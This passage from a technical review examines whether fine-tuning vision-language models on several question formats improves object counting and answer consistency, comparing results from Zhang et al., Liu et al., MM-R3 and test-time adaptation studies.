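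Format II also allows some copying, because the second count repeats the first when the two objects are equally numerous. If the two counts were independent, pairs with one of each object would alone make up 46% of a random selection, or 46,000 repeated counts. If half the claims in format I are true, a model could copy about 117,000 more counts from the claims. Subtracting both would leave the combined set with about 270,000 counts, still more than the 233,000 in the Direct set. The shortcuts therefore reduce the combined set's advantage in counting practice but probably don't remove it.

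### Joining the questions and ordering the answers

Zhang and colleagues put the related yes/no question and the open count in one example because they expected that learning to give both correct answers together would improve outer consistency. But a model trained this way can learn to match its count to the yes/no answer just before it in the text, and the test does not provide that answer. If the two questions were in separate examples, the model would have to get each answer from the picture. They did not train on separate examples, so their experiment cannot show whether joining the questions helped.

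Other developers often put several questions about an image in one training sequence to save computing, but keep the answers independent. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, did this for Molmo, a family of open models. They masked the model's attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on others, so that each question and answer could draw on the image but not on the other questions. This halved the training time and was equivalent to training on separate pairs. *WOW-Seg* (2026) describes a similar mask for a model that names every object in an image in one pass. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that information can also leak from one question to another through the image tokens, if those tokens can draw on the questions.

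Putting several questions in one prompt can also help at inference time. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, gave 22 open models up to 16 questions about an image, first one at a time and then all in one prompt. Asking the questions together corrected 15.4–29.8% of each model's errors but made 4.7–30.8% of its correct answers wrong, and weaker models were harmed most. The net effect ranged from a loss of 12.0 points to a gain of 6.3. The models received no extra training, so these results give no reason to expect a benefit to remain when a model later gets one question alone.

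The order of the answers also matters. Deitke and colleagues trained versions of Molmo to point at each object before or after giving the count, where pointing meant writing the object's coordinates. On photographs from their own counting dataset, accuracy was 86.3% with the points first, 80.2% with the count alone and 77.6% with the count first. Accuracy was only 76.3% when the points were in random places, so extra text alone did not explain the gain.

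A model that points before giving a count, such as Molmo, can read the count off its own numbered points, which resembles the copying in format I. But Molmo also writes the points at test time, and it needs the image to place them. A model trained on format I copies the number from the training prompt, but the test prompt has no number.

Reversing format I, so that the target reads "3. Yes.", would remove most of the shortcut. With half the claims true, copying the claimed number would be right only half the time, and the model could work out the verdict from the text instead. The low score for giving the count before the points is a reason for caution, although a list of coordinates adds much more to the target than one word does.

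### Labels from people and labels from a detector

Even hand-made labels contain errors. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the labels of 500 MSCOCO images used in POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present. Of the "yes" answers the labels implied, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, for instance because a scooter was labeled "motorcycle". Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, mostly because people had missed small or half-hidden objects.

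The wrong "yes" labels matter most for the counting sets, which include only objects that the labels list as present. If the same error rate applied, nearly 22,000 of the 233,000 triples would be about an object that is not in the image. This is rough because POPE uses a particular selection of images. The estimate also excludes images in which the object is present but the count is wrong.

A wrong count does more harm in format I than in the Direct set. Suppose a photograph shows four people, but the annotators missed one behind a window. The Direct example teaches the model to answer 3. If the statement in the format I example gives the count as four, the target is "No. 3.", which teaches the model to reject a true statement and then give a wrong count. The test labels come from the same dataset, so a model can also raise its score by learning MSCOCO's labeling conventions, such as what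 counts as a motorcycle.

An object detector, a model that finds and labels objects, can produce counts much more cheaply. Deitke and colleagues ran one on web images, kept the most numerous kind of object in each image and discarded uncertain detections. This gave 36,000 training images with counts from 0 to 10. People checked only the 1,080 images for validation and testing. A detector's mistakes are likely to be more regular than those of many workers. If it tends to miss half-hidden objects, the omission will appear in every question format built from its counts, and the fine-tuned model will learn to undercount consistently.

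## The counting experiment: what the comparison found

Of the training sets that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2024, the combined set gave the highest macro-F1 for all three models. It was also the largest set, and its lead over direct fine-tuning was small.

All the scores come from the balanced test of 20,200 open counting questions. The F-scores treat each answer as a class. For the answer "3", precision $P$ is the share of the model's "3" answers that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of pictures with three objects for which the model answers "3". The F1 score for that class is

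$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average over ten classes: the numbers 1 to 9, and everything from 10 up. Weighted-F1 weights each class by its share of the test questions. The answers 1 to 3 carry 30% of the weight in macro-F1 and 54% in weighted-F1, so a model that improves only on small counts gains more on the weighted score.

| Model | Training set | Macro-F1 | Weighted-F1 | MAE |
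|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 0.186 | 0.288 | 1.84 |
| | Direct | 0.190 | 0.282 | 1.68 |
| | Format I | 0.198 | 0.302 | 1.70 |
| | Format II | 0.195 | 0.287 | 1.79 |
| | I+II | 0.212 | 0.301 | 1.65 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 0.201 | 0.300 | 2.35 |
| | Direct | 0.235 | 0.324 | 1.63 |
| | Format I | 0.235 | 0.346 | 1.99 |
| | Format II | 0.216 | 0.322 | 1.62 |
| | I+II | 0.255 | 0.364 | 1.50 |
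| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 0.195 | 0.293 | 2.05 |
| | Direct | 0.219 | 0.318 | 1.61 |
| | Format I | 0.225 | 0.331 | 1.69 |
| | Format II | 0.192 | 0.274 | 1.98 |
| | I+II | 0.228 | 0.320 | 1.61 |

Guessing a number from 1 to 10 at random gives a macro-F1 of 0.086, a weighted-F1 of 0.103 and an MAE of 3.56. Always answering "3" is a tougher baseline for the MAE and would give at least 2.2 on this test. Before fine-tuning, InstructBLIP's errors were therefore about as large, on average, as those of a program that ignored the picture.

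### What the 8% measures

I+II's 8% advantage over Direct is the average relative gain in macro-F1. LLaVA's score rose from 0.190 to 0.212 (11.6%), InstructBLIP's from 0.235 to 0.255 (8.5%) and MiniGPT-v2's from 0.219 to 0.228 (4.1%). The average absolute gain is 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The percentages look larger because the starting scores were low.

The other two measures improved less. Weighted-F1 rose by a relative 6.6% on average, with almost no gain for MiniGPT-v2. MAE fell by an average of 3.3%, and most of that came from InstructBLIP. LLaVA's MAE fell by 0.03 and MiniGPT-v2's did not change.

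Still, 1.7 points is a fair amount compared with the gain from direct fine-tuning, which raised macro-F1 by an average of 2.1 points over the untuned models. The combined set raised it by an average of 3.8 points. It also beat the Direct set on eight of the nine scores and tied on the ninth.

An accuracy near 30% on 20,200 questions has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so chance in the choice of test questions probably explains only a few tenths of a point. Zhang and colleagues also report slightly different macro-F1 scores for the untuned MiniGPT-v2, 0.193 in one table and 0.195 in the other. Neither source of variation seems large enough to explain the gains of about two points for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, but MiniGPT-v2's gain of 0.9 points is less certain. Variation between single training runs could be larger than either.

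### One format at a time

Format I alone is the fairest comparison with Direct because the two sets have the same number of examples. The next table gives each set's average change from Direct across the three models. A positive change in MAE means larger errors.

| Training set | Examples | Macro-F1 | Weighted-F1 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format I | 233,000 | +2.3% | +6.0% | +9.4% |
| Format II | 100,000 | −5.9% | −4.2% | +9.6% |
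| I+II | 333,000 | +8.1% | +6.6% | −3.3% |

With the number of examples held equal, the gain in macro-F1 shrank from 8% to about 2%, and InstructBLIP had no gain. The MAE was worse than with direct fine-tuning for all three models. But format I improved weighted-F1 for every model, by nearly as much as the combined set did. Format I might therefore be preferable to direct fine-tuning for someone who mostly needs to count one to three objects, unless they care about the size of the errors.

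Format II alone scored lower than Direct on macro-F1 for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. Most of the macro-F1 gain and all of the MAE gain therefore appeared only when Zhang and colleagues combined the two formats, which also enlarged the training set.

### Could extra training explain the gain?

The combined set has 43% more examples than the Direct set, so extra training may well explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

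Data volume alone probably doesn't explain the combined set's gains for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, because more examples of one kind usually bring diminishing returns. LLaVA gained 0.4 points of macro-F1 from 233,000 direct examples and another 2.2 from the combined set, which had 100,000 more examples. The second gain was more than five times the first, with less than half as much added data. InstructBLIP gained 3.4 points from direct fine-tuning and another 2.0 from the combined set, also more than in proportion to the extra data. Only MiniGPT-v2's gains, 2.4 points and then 0.9, were roughly in proportion.

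The combined set also provided only about 16% more counting practice than the Direct set, excluding counts that a model could copy from the text.

The remaining possible explanations are the variety of the questions, the extra information in the comparisons, and luck in single runs. Variety could help by keeping the connector from adapting too closely to one prompt. This benefit would not depend on whether the model's answers agreed with each other.

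### Small answers and hard comparisons

Zhang and colleagues attribute format I's larger errors to the unbalanced training data, which they think made the models favor small numbers once the yes/no questions were added. InstructBLIP's scores fit this account. Its macro-F1 was the same with format I as with Direct, but its weighted-F1 was 2.2 points higher, so it must have done better on the common, small counts and worse on some of the larger ones.

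But the Direct set contains exactly the same counts, so imbalance alone cannot explain the difference between the two sets, and the yes/no question must contribute to it. One possible reason is the copying shortcut, which gives the model less practice in counting, so it may fall back on the most common answers at test time.

InstructBLIP's MAE was 1.63 after direct fine-tuning and 1.99 after format I, a difference of about 7,300 miscounted objects over the whole test. A few extremely large answers could also produce much of that difference while hardly affecting the F-scores. A tally of how often each model gave each number would distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

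Format I may also bring a real improvement in perceiving number, by narrowing the range of counts a model accepts for a picture. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained $K$ objects, for every $K$ from 0 to 100. When the picture showed a few clearly visible umbrellas, the model accepted a narrow, unbroken range of numbers. In harder scenes the range was wider and had gaps. A false claim close to the true count often falls inside this range, so training on such claims should narrow it.

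Zhang and colleagues suggest that the comparisons in format II are too difficult and too far from the primary task. This explanation is only partly convincing, because every format II example also asks two open counting questions. The format II set was also less than half the size of the others. Too little training would explain why InstructBLIP's macro-F1 ended up between the untuned and directly tuned scores, but not why MiniGPT-v2's F-scores fell below those of the untuned model. Something about the format harmed MiniGPT-v2's performance, perhaps the difficulty of comparing or a learned tendency to answer three questions at once.

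Adding format II to format I nevertheless reduced the MAE for all three models. Zhang and colleagues think comparisons forced the models to attend to the whole image instead of relying on small answers. A simpler possibility is that format II added 200,000 counts with no number in the prompt to copy. Either would reduce large errors, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

### Agreement after training

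Zhang and colleagues treat the gain as evidence that inconsistency causes number hallucination, but they do not report how consistent the models were after training. If consistency did not improve, it cannot have produced the gain. They also suggest that the method could extend to other hallucinations, but they did not test whether those became rarer.

Zhang and colleagues do describe one success, on a picture of five bicycles. A model trained on the Direct set answered 3, and one trained on I+II answered 5. They believe consistency training made the model think more carefully. One picture is very weak evidence for that, and the test prompt asks for a single number, with no reasoning written out first.

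A later experiment casts doubt on whether training a model to give two matching answers together makes it consistent. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to write the coordinates of every object in an image and then the count. The training images were synthetic and showed 1 to 9 objects, and the number of points matched the count in every example.

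On images of 10 to 18 objects, the stated count matched the number of points the model gave in 99% of cases for InternVL3.5, 78% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 49% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 21% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This is a hard test because the counts are outside the range the models had trained on, and the models were more consistent within that range. Even so, training on matching answers did not reliably teach the models to give matching answers.

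On these larger counts, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote the right number of points 80% of the time but stated the right total only 19% of the time. It had usually found the objects and then reported the wrong number, which is the kind of fault Zhang and colleagues hoped to repair.

### Stronger versions of direct fine-tuning

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 comparison on other models, but its baseline, direct fine-tuning, has produced much larger gains in later work. Alghisi and colleagues also trained their four models to give only the count. This raised accuracy on real photographs of 1 to 10 objects by 20 to 30 points, to between 69% and 75%. In the 2024 comparison, direct fine-tuning raised macro-F1 by 0.4 to 3.4 points.

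The two measures are not interchangeable, and several things could explain the difference: the later models were better, the training counts were balanced, the photographs were more alike, and the training used LoRA instead of updating only the connector. Still, the 2024 baseline looks weak, which would make it easier to beat.

Which part of the model was trained may have mattered a good deal. In an earlier study, *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer where counting goes wrong by training simple classifiers to predict the count from a model's internal vectors. A classifier using LLaVA-OneVision's last layer was almost always right on synthetic images, while the model's own answers were about 30 points less accurate. They concluded that the output layer, which turns the final vector into a word, was the main source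 of error.

They then trained only that layer, on data in which every count was equally common. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 points on synthetic images and 4.5 points on photographs. If the fault does lie at the output, Zhang and colleagues trained the wrong part of the model.

The diagnosis is open to dispute. Che and colleagues argue in *Counting Circuits* that simple synthetic pictures make the classifiers unreliable, because a classifier can reach 99% on them even before the model has processed the input. The much smaller gain on photographs also suggests that the output layer is only part of the problem there. But unreliable classifiers would not explain why the training improved all five models.

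*Counting Circuits* also includes one of the models from 2024. Che and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and two Qwen models on 8,000 synthetic images of black dots or colored polygons, using only open counting questions. They added a loss term that directed the models' attention to the objects and sharpened the attention of selected components. The table shows results averaged over three random seeds on PixMo-Count, a benchmark of photographs with 2 to 10 objects.

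| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | MAE before | MAE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.9% | 32.6% | 1.81 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8% | 64.2% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 67.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

LLaVA's result closely resembles the one from direct fine-tuning in 2024, when its MAE fell from 1.84 to 1.68 and its macro-F1 hardly changed. In both experiments, its answers got closer to the true count, but not many more were exactly right. Its small gain from the Direct set was therefore probably typical of the model rather than the result of an unlucky run, which makes the extra 2.2 points from the combined set more interesting.

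The newer models gained more from the same training, so starting with a better model does not necessarily mean a smaller gain. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary supervised fine-tuning accounted for 2.9 points of the 5.4-point gain, and the changes to attention accounted for the rest. All of these models still score well below the 92% that Jia and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a sample from the same benchmark.

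### Gains that do not transfer

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on photographs from one dataset, MSCOCO. Later results suggest that this can hide side effects. In *SITUATE* (2026), Peinl, Tischler and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four sets of roughly 23,000 examples each. Two sets shared the same questions and rendered scenes of cubes, spheres, cones and cylinders, but one gave short answers and the other gave long answers that counted the objects region by region. The third set contained photographs from PixMo-Count, and the fourth mixed rendered scenes with photographs.

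| Training set | Rendered scenes | PixMo-Count | CountBench | TallyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 51.8% | 81.9% | 25.5% |
| Rendered, short answers | 29.5% | 54.4% | 67.4% | 24.3% |
| Rendered, long answers | 50.3% | 35.6% | 47.1% | 21.7% |
| Photographs | 27.3% | 62.7% | 85.1% | 28.7% |
| Mixed | 52.7% | 60.0% | 81.9% | 27.5% |

Training on long answers raised accuracy on the rendered scenes by 14 points and lowered it by 35 on CountBench, another set of counting questions about photographs. Training on short answers made the model worse even on the kind of scene it had trained on. Changing only the form of the answers thus moved scores by 20 points or more in either direction, far more than any difference between training sets in the 2024 experiment.

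The mixed set had the best average, 55.5%, compared with 51.0% for photographs alone and 48.9% for the untuned model. Variety helped here without a larger training set. But the result only loosely supports mixing question formats, because the variety was in the images and Peinl and colleagues also balanced the counts better in the mixed set.

*AV-Reasoner* (2025) describes a similar problem in counting from audio and video. Supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on the training dataset but lowered it on others. Training the model to locate the relevant evidence helped counting more than training on general questions did.

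### Adding locations to the count

Pointing, where the model writes coordinates before the count, is the best-studied addition to counting training. In the 2026 comparison by Alghisi and colleagues, models that did this beat models that gave only the count by 2.6 to 11.9 points (7.1 on average) on real photographs. Both versions trained on the same images and questions, so extra examples cannot explain the gain. However, the coordinates are extra labels, and the model also writes them at test time.

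When Alghisi and colleagues gave the model the correct coordinates and replaced the picture with a black one, accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point, so the model takes its total from the coordinates. The models in the 2024 experiment had no coordinates to use, so the gain from pointing does not show that practice in a second format improves counting without them.

Pointing also seems to need training. Without training, asking for coordinates lowered accuracy on larger counts for all five models that Alghisi and colleagues tried. Jia and colleagues let nine models place numbered tags on the image. This helped four on photographs with few objects, but the gain was statistically clear for only one. Giving a model the output of a separate object detector can work without training. In *GroundCount* (2026), this raised counting accuracy by 6.6 points, to 81.3%, for the best of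 five models.

Extra supervision on the points may add little once a model has learned to use them. *High-Resolution Visual Reasoning via Multi-Turn Grounding-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that pointed to each object before counting and was rewarded when the final count was correct. Adding a reward for accurate points changed its two test scores from 81.0 to 81.9 and from 35.0 to 34.9. The model had already learned to place its points well because this helped it count.

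Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) came closer to multi-format fine-tuning in *Point, Detect, Count*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical images with five kinds of task: counting, pointing, drawing boxes, and counting combined with each of the other two. The mean absolute error on plain counting questions fell from 9.86 to 0.26. They predicted that a model trained on all the tasks would outperform models trained on one, but they compared the multi-task model only with the untuned model, so most of the improvement could have come from seeing polyps and sperm cells in training.

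Gautam and colleagues found that the model counted less accurately when a question combined counting with another task. The mean absolute error (MAE) was 1.52 when the model also had to point and 1.37 when it also had to draw boxes, both higher than for plain counting questions. The test images differed between tasks, so harder images may explain some of the difference. Longer training reduced the average error on plain counts from 0.39 to 0.26 but raised the mean squared error from 1.25 to 2.62. The typical answer improved, but the worst mistakes became larger or more frequent.

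## Separating more formats from more training

In the counting experiment, the most varied training set was also the largest, so extra training could explain part of its gain. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) controlled for training-set size in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, a study of language models without vision. They fine-tuned copies of one model on either several question formats or an equal number of examples in a single format. Training on several formats made the model much better at answering the same question in every format, but the copy trained on a single format did slightly better in that format.

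### Rewriting one question twelve ways

Liu and colleagues started with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from six public benchmarks of exam-style knowledge, some in English and some in Chinese. Many such questions make no sense without their options, for example "which of the following is incorrect?" The team therefore used four language models to check whether each question would also work as a true/false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open question. Only the 30,669 questions that passed with at least three models went on to the next stage.

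One of the four models, picked at random each time, then wrote three versions of the question in each of the four formats. Two of the others reviewed every version, and the fourth settled any disagreement. If any version failed three times, Liu and colleagues dropped the whole question. This left 11,842 items with twelve versions each, or 142,104 versions in total. Human annotators checking a sample judged that 97.8% of the versions kept the original meaning and 91.7% kept the original answer. About one version in twelve may therefore have an unsuitable reference answer, which limits how well any model can score across all four formats.

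Liu and colleagues kept 2,366 items for testing and trained on the other 9,476. All twelve versions of an item stayed on the same side of this split, so no model trained on a test question in another form. They compared five conditions, mainly with GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters:

- **Untuned.** The model gets no further training.
- **All formats.** The training set contains all twelve versions of every item, about 114,000 examples.
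- **Random 30%.** A random 30% of items appear in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. This gives about 54,000 examples.
- **Targeted 30%.** The training set has the same size and structure, but the items in four formats are those on which the untuned model's accuracy varied most between formats.
- **Size-matched control.** The training set contains only multiple-choice questions, repeated until there are about 54,000.

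Each run updated all of the model's parameters in one pass through its training set.

### Solving an item once or every time

For each item $q$ and format $f$, let $s_f(q) = 1$ if the model answers at least two of the three versions correctly, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues summarize the results over $N$ test items with two scores:

$$\text{pass@4} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q I\Big[\sum_f s_f(q) \geq 1\Big], \qquad \text{pass}^4 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q I\Big[\sum_f s_f(q) = 4\Big],$$

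where $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Pass@4 is the share of items that the model solves in at least one format, and pass^4 is the share that it solves in all four. Their ratio, pass^4 divided by pass@4, is what Liu and colleagues call cross-format robustness. It is the share of items solved in every format among those solved in any.

Guessing inflates pass@4. A model that flips a coin on true/false questions gets at least two of three right half the time. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing achieves this 16% of the time. A model that knew nothing could therefore reach a pass@4 of about 58%, since

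$$1 - (1 - 0.5)(1 - 0.156) = 0.578.$$

A model that guessed would have a pass^4 close to zero, because fill-in-the-blank and open questions are hard to answer by luck. Pass^4 is therefore the more informative score. Lucky true/false answers also distort the ratio by enlarging its denominator.

### What the extra formats added

The table shows the results for GLM4-9B. The last four columns give the share of items solved in each format.

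| Training | Examples | pass@4 | pass^4 | Multiple choice | True/false | Blank | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 | 76.7% | 12.1% | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| All formats | 114,000 | 92.2% | 19.6% | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| Random 30% | 54,000 | 90.4% | 17.0% | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| Targeted 30% | 54,000 | 90.2% | 17.8% | 51.1% | 73.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
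| Size-matched control | 54,000 | 81.6% | 12.1% | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |

Training on all formats raised pass^4 from 12.1% to 19.6%, while the control left it at 12.1%. But the all-formats run had twice as many examples as the control. The fair comparison is between the control and the two 30% runs, which had the same amount of training and reached 17.0% and 17.8%. Variety in format therefore added 5 to 6 points, far too much to be explained by which items were in the test.

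The result also held for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a pass^4 of 6.7% before training, 6.8% after the control and 13.0% after the random 30% run.

Some of this gain comes from better accuracy in the individual formats, and some comes from the model solving the same items across formats more often. Every item solved in all four formats is also solved as a fill-in-the-blank question, so the two effects can be separated by dividing pass^4 by fill-in-the-blank accuracy. This gives the share of items solved as blanks that the model also solved in the other three formats. The share was 49% for the untuned model, 53% for the control and 61–62% for the 30% runs. The model therefore became more consistent on facts that it could already produce without options.

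Liu and colleagues report that the control slightly reduced robustness, from 15.8% to 14.8%. This ratio fell only because the control solved more items in at least one format than the untuned model did. Both solved the same number in all four formats.

They conclude that robustness comes mainly from the variety of formats, not from extra training alone. Their results support this for the four formats in the test, but the control had no training in three of them. Much of the advantage could come from training on true/false questions before being tested on them. A stronger test of variety would use a format that none of the models had trained on.

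### The format that matters

For a user who needs only one format, the relevant column is multiple choice, where the control scored highest at 53.2%. Its lead over the all-formats run is 13 items out of 2,366, which chance could easily explain. Its lead over the 30% runs, which had the same number of examples, is 1.6 to 2.1 points and more likely to be real.

This is the opposite of the counting result, where training on several formats beat direct fine-tuning on the primary task. One reason may be that every example in the counting sets also asked for at least one open count, so adding formats didn't reduce practice on the primary task. In the text experiment, the training set had a fixed size, so examples in other formats replaced multiple-choice ones. The 30% runs contained about 28,000 multiple-choice examples and the control contained 54,000, although nearly half of the control's examples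 were repeats.

Another possible reason is that extra formats help more with images than with text. A photograph contains evidence for the answer, and training on a different question about it might teach the model to extract more of that evidence. But answering a text question in another form will not give the model a historical date it never learned.

None of the five conditions trained on the 28,000 multiple-choice examples alone. Such a run would show whether the extra formats help or hurt multiple-choice accuracy when the amount of multiple-choice training stays the same. Training on all formats raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 52.7%, so the added questions at least did not cancel the benefit of the multiple-choice training.

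### Small doses, larger models and unfamiliar questions

Liu and colleagues also tried presenting only 10% of items, about 950, in all four formats. This raised pass^4 to 16.2% with randomly chosen items and 16.8% with targeted ones, more than half of the gain from rewriting every item. The model can't have learned many of the tested facts from so few items. It probably learned how to answer each kind of question, using knowledge it already had.

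Choosing items by how much their accuracy varied is of doubtful value. It gave a slightly higher pass^4 than random choice for GLM4-9B, but at 30% it did worse for Llama-3.1-8B (11.9% against 13.0%). Liu and colleagues therefore call it a useful rule of thumb rather than a generally better method.

Larger models have less to gain. The untuned GLM4-32B had a pass^4 of 26.0%, well above the smaller model's score after training on all formats. Training GLM4-32B on all formats raised its pass^4 to 31.1%, and the targeted 30% run raised it to 28.0%. This model had no size-matched control, so additional training might explain some of the improvement.

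The gains also shrank on questions from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested the GLM4-9B models on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 54.3% | 62.1% | 23.4% |
| All formats | 55.2% | 62.3% | 24.6% |
| Random 30% | 55.1% | 60.7% | 23.5% |
| Targeted 30% | 54.9% | 60.5% | 24.5% |
| Size-matched control | 56.0% | 62.6% | 22.3% |

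The control was again best on multiple choice. It was also best on true/false questions, which it was never trained on, and worst on open questions. Training on all formats had raised true/false accuracy by 15 points on the main test, but by only 0.1 points before rounding on this one. The model seems to have learned to answer the training set's style of true/false question, or the kind of knowledge question behind it, more than true/false questions in general.

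Liu and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend directly to multimodal models, which can also fail to detect a fact in the input.

### Rewording questions about images

In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) trained multimodal models on varied versions of the same question or picture. Their benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model answers three rewordings of a question about a photograph or an infographic. In the second, it describes a place shown in four visual styles, including mosaic and grayscale. In the third, it names an object hidden behind different masks.

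All the rewordings are open questions, so the format does not vary. The benchmark measures something close to inner consistency, and it cannot show whether a yes/no question helps with an open one.

A program turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and counts two answers as consistent if their similarity exceeds 0.7. An answer counts as accurate if it contains the reference answer. People judged 93% of sampled rewordings and 86% of sampled restyled images equivalent to the originals, so even a perfect model might not score 100% for consistency.

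Chou and colleagues trained an *adapter*, a small network placed between the model's input vectors and its language model. The adapter processes the whole sequence of image and question vectors in both directions, condenses it into one summary vector, and converts that summary into three extra vectors, which go in front of the original sequence. They froze the rest of the model. They trained the adapter with the ordinary supervised loss on correct answers and no agreement objective, although they describe it as trained to minimize inconsistency.

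On reworded questions, the adapter raised consistency by 9.8 points for BLIP-2 and 10 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it raised LLaVA's accuracy by only 1.8 points. The next table gives results for a version with a separate adapter for each task and for a LLaVA model fine-tuned with LoRA on the benchmark's training data plus LLaVA's original training data. Each cell gives accuracy, then consistency, in percent.

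| Model | Reworded questions | Restyled images | Masked objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, untuned | 25.1 / 48.2 | 13.0 / 38.4 | 27.9 / 82.4 |
| BLIP-2, adapters | 27.6 / 61.8 | 36.7 / 49.0 | 54.6 / 90.1 |
| LLaVA, untuned, temperature 0.7 | 26.9 / 32.5 | 9.6 / 19.0 | 20.1 / 25.9 |
| LLaVA, untuned, temperature 0 | 31.0 / 48.5 | 10.5 / 50.1 | 28.7 / 68.0 |
| LLaVA, adapters | 31.4 / 43.2 | 18.1 / 32.6 | 58.6 / 62.0 |
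| LLaVA, LoRA | 28.0 / 40.9 | 27.4 / 29.9 | 50.5 / 56.3 |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among probable answers, and at 0 it always chooses the most probable one. Chou and colleagues compared the scores of LLaVA trained with adapters with the untuned model's scores at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 0, the untuned model was more consistent than the trained one on all three tasks. Someone who wanted more consistent answers from LLaVA could therefore have set the temperature to 0 instead of training it.

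BLIP-2 gives cleaner evidence because its scores barely changed with temperature. On reworded questions, its consistency rose by 13.6 points and its accuracy by 2.5. Its accuracy rose by 24 and 27 points on the other two tasks, and Chou and colleagues attribute these larger gains to the models never having trained on that kind of data. Naming a hidden object is a new skill for the models, and practice alone could produce most of such a gain.

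The experiment has no size-matched control, such as an adapter trained on equally many questions in their original wording, so it can't show how much of the improvement on reworded questions came from the variety of formats rather than from more training. The LoRA result suggests that the adapter's design was not essential, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also raised accuracy on every task.

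To check for lost abilities, Chou and colleagues tested LLaVA on OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require outside knowledge. Accuracy fell from 58.0% to 57.1% after the adapter training. The small drop is only weak evidence against general damage, because OKVQA was also one of the two sources of the reworded training questions. The result is also discouraging for anyone hoping to improve a primary task this way, since training on reworded OKVQA questions did not make the model better at answering the originals.

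### Adapting the model to each question

A later method tries to get consistent answers without any correct answers to train on. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, adjust the model separately for each test question. They first run the model on several equivalent versions of the question or image. Then they make a few small updates to the model's parameters, usually between one and four, to reduce the loss

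$$L = \alpha L_{\text{agree}} + \beta L_{\text{majority}}.$$

The first term measures how much the model's probabilities for possible tokens, averaged over each answer, differ between versions. For the second term, the method groups similar answers and treats the most frequent answer in the largest group as correct for every version. The adaptive form tries several numbers of updates and keeps the number that makes the answers agree most.

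Most of the gain in consistency came from the majority term. In a test with the model LLaVA-Next on reworded questions, consistency was 52.3% before any updates, 52.9% with the other term alone, 85.6% with the majority term alone and 90.2% with both.

Chou and colleagues also compared the method with the LLaVA model fine-tuned on the MM-R3 training data. Each cell again gives accuracy, then consistency, in percent. The 2025 accuracy scoring allows small spelling differences, so the scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones.

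| Task | Untuned | Fine-tuned on correct answers | Adapted to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 36.2 / 48.6 | 42.6 / 63.8 | 39.6 / 79.1 |
| Restyled images | 9.6 / 19.0 | 25.5 / 50.9 | 17.9 / 33.9 |
| Masked objects | 16.1 / 65.6 | 63.9 / 75.0 | 31.0 / 72.1 |

On reworded questions, adaptation raised consistency by 31 points, compared with 15 for fine-tuning, but it raised accuracy only about half as much as fine-tuning did. The correct answers in the training data apparently improved accuracy in a way that agreement alone could not. Fine-tuning also looks better here than in the 2024 results. Its 15-point gain in consistency is measured from a score that matches the untuned LLaVA at temperature 0, so turning off random sampling would not account for the gain.

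For the restyled images, however, the untuned score of 19.0% matches the 2024 result at temperature 0.7. The 2024 result at temperature 0 was 50.1%, and fine-tuning reached 50.9%, so most of the apparent gain in consistency on this task could come from the choice of baseline.

The newer model, Qwen2-VL, is the clearest example of consistency rising with little gain in accuracy. Adaptation raised its consistency on restyled images from 61.7% to 99.1%, but its accuracy only from 21.1% to 22.6%. On masked objects, consistency rose from 34.6% to 99.5% and accuracy from 29.1% to 30.4%. The accuracy test uses string matching, which is a crude way to score a description of a place, and the answers did move closer in meaning to the reference answers. But most of them still failed the test.

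Adaptation helped more when the model was already likely to be right. On reworded questions, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 72.1%. This is expected from a method that pushes every answer toward the most common one. When most versions of a question get a correct answer, the update corrects the others, but when most get the same wrong answer, it pushes the others toward that mistake.

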